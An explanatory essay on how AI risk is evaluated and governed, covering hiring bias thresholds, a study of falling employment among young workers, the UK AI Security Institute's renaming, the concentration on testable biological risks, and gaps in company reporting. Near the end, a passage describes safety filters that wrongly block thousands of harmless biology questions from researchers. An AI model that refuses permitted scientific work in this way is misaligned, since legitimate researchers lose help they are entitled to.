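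Even with good data on an employer's decisions, people could disagree about whether those decisions were fair. Imagine that 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and that 50 in one group and 30 in the other have the required qualification. An AI tool that selects every qualified person and nobody else treats equally qualified people alike, but it selects the second group at only 60% of the first group's rate. If the qualification is hard for the second group to get, or has little to do with the job, many people would call the outcome unfair.

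American employment guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as a sign of possible discrimination if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, though an employer could try to justify the difference. The tool in the example would fail that test. Officials could set a threshold for discrimination decades before anyone had one for AI and biology because they had first chosen which kind of inequality to look for.

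### The employment gap for young workers

Job loss is easier to count than discrimination, but its cause is harder to establish. In August 2025 the Stanford University economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a study of records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They compared occupations in which AI can do much of the work, such as software development and customer service, with those in which it can do little. Since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to the less exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations had not seen a similar decline.

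A relative decline can be larger than the actual loss of jobs. If a company goes from 100 young software developers to 94 while its young staff in other jobs grow from 100 to 108, the number of developers has fallen by 13% relative to the others (94/108 = 0.87), but only six developer jobs have disappeared. The rest of the gap comes from growth in the other jobs, and nobody can directly observe whether developer jobs would have shared in that growth without AI.

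ChatGPT came out in late 2022, soon after American interest rates began to rise sharply. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were starting to cut back, and a change in US tax rules had made software development more expensive. The rate rises, the cutbacks and the tax change could each have reduced the hiring of young developers even without language models.

The Stanford economists anticipated much of this. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same company, so that a shock to the whole company would affect both. The pattern was similar when they left out technology companies, and the declines were concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. These results make the AI explanation more credible but do not rule out the others. For example, high interest rates may lead a bank to postpone new software while it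 keeps hiring for its branches, and the shock would then fall on the bank's exposed jobs.

In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale University reported no discernible disruption to the labour market as a whole in the 33 months since ChatGPT's release. This is compatible with the Stanford finding. People in their early twenties in the most exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce, so even a serious effect on them could be barely visible in the national figures.

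An uplift trial could not settle the dispute, because the same result is consistent with large job losses and with none. Researchers can give a model to randomly chosen programmers and measure how much faster they work, but not how many programmers employers will then want. If AI makes each programmer 25% more productive, a company needs only 80 people for the work that 100 used to do. But if cheaper software leads customers to order 25% more of it, the company needs 100 again.

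Even a firm answer about AI's effect on jobs would not suit an if-then commitment. Many companies' models contribute to any change in hiring, so one developer probably could not prevent it by holding back its own. Some people would also accept the loss of certain jobs in exchange for cheaper services, if the people affected got help. Governments can respond with training, taxes or benefits without knowing which model was responsible.

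### The UK institute's change of name

The British government founded its testing institute, the AI Safety Institute, in 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also said in the announcement that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

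The government cited national security, protection from crime, and public confidence in a technology it was counting on for economic growth. It did not argue that bias was too hard to measure. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that the announcement partly presented existing priorities in a new way.

The institute continued some work on harms to society. Its researchers helped run both sets of persuasion experiments, and it funded the 2026 study. It could justify studying persuasion as a security matter because a hostile state or a fraudster might use it, whereas bias usually involves no attacker. That distinction follows the government's idea of what a security institute is for, and has little to do with which is easier to test.

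Disagreement about values was therefore a bigger obstacle than measurement for both persuasion and bias. Researchers could measure changes in opinion more exactly than any effect of AI on novices in a laboratory, but people did not agree on which changes were harmful or how much damage they would do. For employment, the harder problem was attribution, since the economists could measure the gap but not how much of it AI had caused. There is much less disagreement about values over biological weapons, because hardly anyone thinks there is a legitimate way to use one.

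## What the focus on testable biological risk left out

Critics say that the focus on biological weapons drew attention away from other dangers. This criticism combines two complaints that need different evidence. One is that some risks are untested, perhaps only because they are hard to measure. The other is that some risks were displaced, meaning that people would have worked on them if they had not been busy with biology. Showing displacement requires evidence of what people would otherwise have done, which is hard to find.

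### Experts, states and design models

Companies set their main biological thresholds with people who have little training in mind, and the three published laboratory trials all recruited novices. Experts received more attention in written tests, such as OpenAI's 2024 trial, in which half the participants had doctorates. Peppin and colleagues note that in early 2025 OpenAI rated its deep research tool a "medium" risk because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a written exercise with a model and 37% with only the internet, though none of their plans was fully workable. Stelling and colleagues quote one framework that also has a threshold for helping someone with a doctorate develop a new kind of weapon.

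Companies did consider experts, but the evidence about them covers only written plans. Suppose a model doubles anyone's chance of getting the planning right, from 20% to 40%. A novice who would succeed in the laboratory one time in a thousand gains 0.02 percentage points overall, while a specialist who would succeed half the time gains 10 points, or 500 times as much. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people have the necessary skills and access to materials. If everyone were equally likely to try, it would take 15 million novices to add as much risk as those specialists. These probabilities are invented, but they show that the case for focusing on novices depends on whether there are very many of them and whether they can do at least some of the laboratory work.

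State programmes are even harder to study, because they are secret and no company can recruit one for a trial. The risk from them is therefore poorly tested, but there is little sign that anyone set it aside for risks that are easier to test. In 2025, Anthropic had a separate threshold for state programmes, with three tests specific to it.

There is a stronger case that biological design models were neglected. Unlike chatbots, these models learn mainly from genetic or protein data, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. Peppin and colleagues recommended that policymakers focus on models built for biology rather than on all general-purpose models. Several of these researchers worked for Cohere or Mistral, which sell general-purpose models, so the advice suited their employers. They did not think the design models of the time were very dangerous either,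 because biological data were scarce, expensive and often private, and the models' predictions were unreliable outside simulations.

In a 2026 commentary for War on the Rocks, a website on defence and security, a bioengineering researcher describes rapid progress since then. The share of designed proteins that successfully bind to their chosen target rose from about one in a thousand in 2022 to about half in 2025. Whole viruses are much harder to design. In one Stanford project, only about 5% of the designs were viable, and turning a design into a virus still took a lot of skilled manual work. The researcher considers these specialised tools more important than chatbots for biological design, and notes that they cost far less to develop.

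Biological design models are hard to regulate because of their low cost. President Biden's executive order set a special compute limit for biological models, but Peppin and colleagues thought compute limits were impractical for tools that need so little computing. They added that a developer could easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data in training. The order no longer applies, and the state laws in California, New York and Illinois start at a compute level a thousand times higher than the order's limit for biological models. AI companies test their own products, so a chatbot developer has little reason to test a university's design model.

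Peppin and colleagues also wanted researchers to study the whole chain of events leading to an attack, including materials, equipment, laboratory work and release. They knew of no study that linked better access to information with success at the later stages. Active Site's trial has since covered part of the laboratory work, but participants were given the materials. Nobody could ethically test a release.

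Governments can still act on the physical stages without such a test. The researcher in War on the Rocks sees orders for synthetic DNA as the clearest point to intervene. The chief executives of some of the largest AI companies have signed an open letter calling for laws to require screening of those orders. Concern about AI seems to have brought support to this older biosecurity measure.

### What companies report about other harms

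Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers and outsiders publish about seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data. They read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored the detail on each subject from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation properly). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

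Part of that gap comes from the method. Reuel and colleagues found outside studies by searching for each subject, so their count for bias would have left out any study that ignored it, while a developer whose report ignored bias got a zero. But the developers' average is low even without the comparison, since even a vague mention scored 1.

The scores also changed over time. The table gives averages for models released in the third quarter of each year.

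| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content, such as hate speech | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2023 | 12 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

Average reporting on bias fell and then partly recovered, but the average depends on which developers released models each quarter. Reuel and colleagues also compared developers with their own earlier reports and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic.

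Measurability does not easily explain the fall in environmental reporting. Energy use is a physical quantity, and developers used to report it, even if data centres do not always disclose everything needed to work out the emissions. One of the ten developers' representatives whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that companies often run evaluations only if these help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, and that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate.

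Other interviewees did mention measurement. One thought sensitive content got more attention partly because it was easier to define and measure than the other subjects, and another said there were no evaluations for bias because it depends so much on context. Ease of measurement probably does affect what companies report, but it did not keep them reporting their environmental impact once doing so became inconvenient.

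Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity evaluations, so their scores can't be used to tell whether biology displaced these subjects. Silva (2026) offers a closer comparison in *Whose Safety?*, using language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, safety research rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers. Research on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7%, although the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213, as the conferences grew.

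Work on biological risk is very unlikely to have caused this, because only one of the 2,182 safety papers was mainly about that subject. The count understates the work, since researchers publish many biological tests in company reports instead. But most of the growth in safety papers came from subjects such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and resistance to attacks.

Silva also found that eight of the safety papers mentioned race and none named Black communities. This is partly because the definitions put most work on social bias under ethics. Silva argues that the field separates "catastrophe" from "bias" according to who is harmed, with little regard to how severe the harm is. Most companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although NVIDIA's and Cohere's cover it. NVIDIA's requires cases of unlawful discrimination at scale to go to an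 independent ethics committee, which shows that a company can write a rule for this harm without a test score.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six American universities. Over time, the companies focused more on aligning and testing models before release and less on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance. Universities do not write safety frameworks, so the companies' concern with biological weapons is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortage of research in these areas. Strauss and colleagues attribute it to commercial incentives and outsiders' lack of access to data on how people use AI products.

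Companies also leave out harms that have already happened. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' securities filings. The filings omitted 95% to 100% of incidents involving disinformation or the concentration of power, and 55% to 64% of those involving privacy, employment or discrimination. They omitted 33% of technical failures of AI systems overall, though that share had fallen to 19%. However, filings are meant for investors, and a company may omit an incident because it did not threaten profits.

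### Military AI and the right to decide

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) make the most direct claim of displacement in *Mind the Gap*, where they argue that the focus on CBRN weapons "occluded" debate about military uses of AI that already put civilians' lives at risk, namely surveillance and target selection. Fear of CBRN weapons led policymakers towards compute limits and restrictions on releasing model weights. Neither measure deals with the personal data in commercial models, which an army could use to find and target people. Almost no model at the time reached the executive order's compute limit, so military users had little to report.

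Khlaaf and colleagues make a good case that the rules had this gap, but they did not measure how much attention each subject received. Governments have their own reasons to keep military systems out of public rules, and might have done so even if nobody had mentioned biological weapons. Khlaaf and colleagues also acknowledge that the targeting systems in Gaza, which they cite as a warning, were not built on general-purpose models.

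In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published by the AI Now Institute in April 2025, two of the three, Khlaaf and Myers West, went on to ask who should decide how much risk is acceptable. They rely on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the study of nuclear risk. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much of it the public will tolerate. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, close to the risks people accept in everyday life. Engineers can check a design against such a limit. Under the strictest industrial standard that Khlaaf and Myers West describe, a protective system may fail at most once in 10,000 times it is needed.

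They argue that AI companies have taken over both jobs. Their paper is mainly about military AI, but the objection applies well to biology. Anthropic ran the planning trial for Claude Opus 4 and also chose which results would count as acceptable or dangerous. No public body had agreed to those thresholds. Later in 2025, California's legislature answered part of the objection by defining how much harm counts as catastrophic, but it did not say what probability of such an event is acceptable.

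A legislature would have trouble going further and limiting the risk itself. Nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves and count failures, whereas there have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks to learn from. If the law capped the yearly chance of an epidemic caused with a model's help at one in a million, nobody could show whether a given model met the limit. This is a good reason for legislators to rely on capability tests, but not a reason to let companies choose the pass marks.

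### Costs of the tests themselves

Biological tests are also unusually hard to check, even though part of biology's appeal was that companies could publish numbers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a "transparency-security trade-off", in which openness lets outsiders hold a company to account but may also help people who want to do harm. Companies therefore keep the marking schemes for attack plans private, so readers cannot check some of the most important numbers. For example, outsiders could not judge the revised scheme behind Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.

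The safeguards that follow from these tests hinder legitimate research. Suppose a company receives a million questions about biology, 100 of them from people planning harm. Its filter stops 95 of the 100 and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. That is about 5,000 harmless questions, or more than 98% of everything the filter blocks. The filter may still be worthwhile if one of the 95 could have led to an epidemic, but scientists bear most of the inconvenience.

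These figures are invented because companies do not seem to have published real ones. Their actions suggest that they consider the burden on researchers significant. Anthropic exempts vetted researchers from some of its filters, and OpenAI offers approved organisations the more permissive GPT-Rosalind-6. An independent scientist without approval still gets the stricter version.

A low score may also reassure people too much. Yu and colleagues warn that tests of familiar risks can create "unwarranted confidence", and found that only 72 of the 210 safety tests they reviewed specified which risks they covered. Reassurance can also quickly become outdated. In June 2025, Peppin and colleagues presented their review, which concluded that current chatbots did not pose an immediate biological risk. But the newest model in the four trials they compared was Claude 3, from March 2024. A month before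 the presentation, Anthropic had activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger.

Peppin and colleagues may still have been right, since Active Site later found that mid-2025 models gave novices no clear benefit. Peppin and colleagues also called it irresponsible to dismiss the risk from future models.

### Whether other risks would have gained

One defence of the focus on biology is how severe a pandemic could be, even if nobody can say confidently how likely a deliberate one is. Silva would reply that smaller harms also add up, and cites a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients for extra care. Severity is a reason to give biology a high priority, but not to study chatbots more than design models, or novices more than trained scientists, since experts with good tools could presumably do the most damage.

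Supporters can also argue that biological testing produced methods and safeguards that helped with other risks. The clearest example is the security that Anthropic introduced for Claude Opus 4 alongside biological safeguards, because preventing theft of the model also prevents thieves from using it for cyberattacks or fraud. Anthropic also built a nuclear classifier after its biological one.

The evidence on methods is more mixed. Gupta and colleagues extended one trial design to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and concluded that testers in general should keep early warning signs separate from confirmed findings. But political scientists were running randomised experiments on persuasion, and security specialists were holding hacking contests, long before chatbots were tested on virology. As for institutions, SecureBio now has government contracts in the US and the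 EU, but they are for biological testing.

Finally, societal harms might have been neglected even without the focus on biological risk. The reasons developers gave Reuel and colleagues for this neglect were commercial pressure, politics, legal risk and a lack of good methods. The British government cited security and economic growth when it moved its institute away from work on bias. Money is unlikely to have been the constraint, since even Active Site's trial cost very little for companies this size. The virologists who wrote exam questions could not easily have audited hiring software instead. Legislators' time is more limited, and biology may have taken some that would have gone to other subjects, but no published study appears to have measured this.

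It is more plausible that the focus on testable risk displaced other work within biology than outside it. Few people can design a good biosecurity test, and many of them spent these years writing questions for chatbots and planning trials with novices. They could instead have studied biological design models or people already trained in biology.
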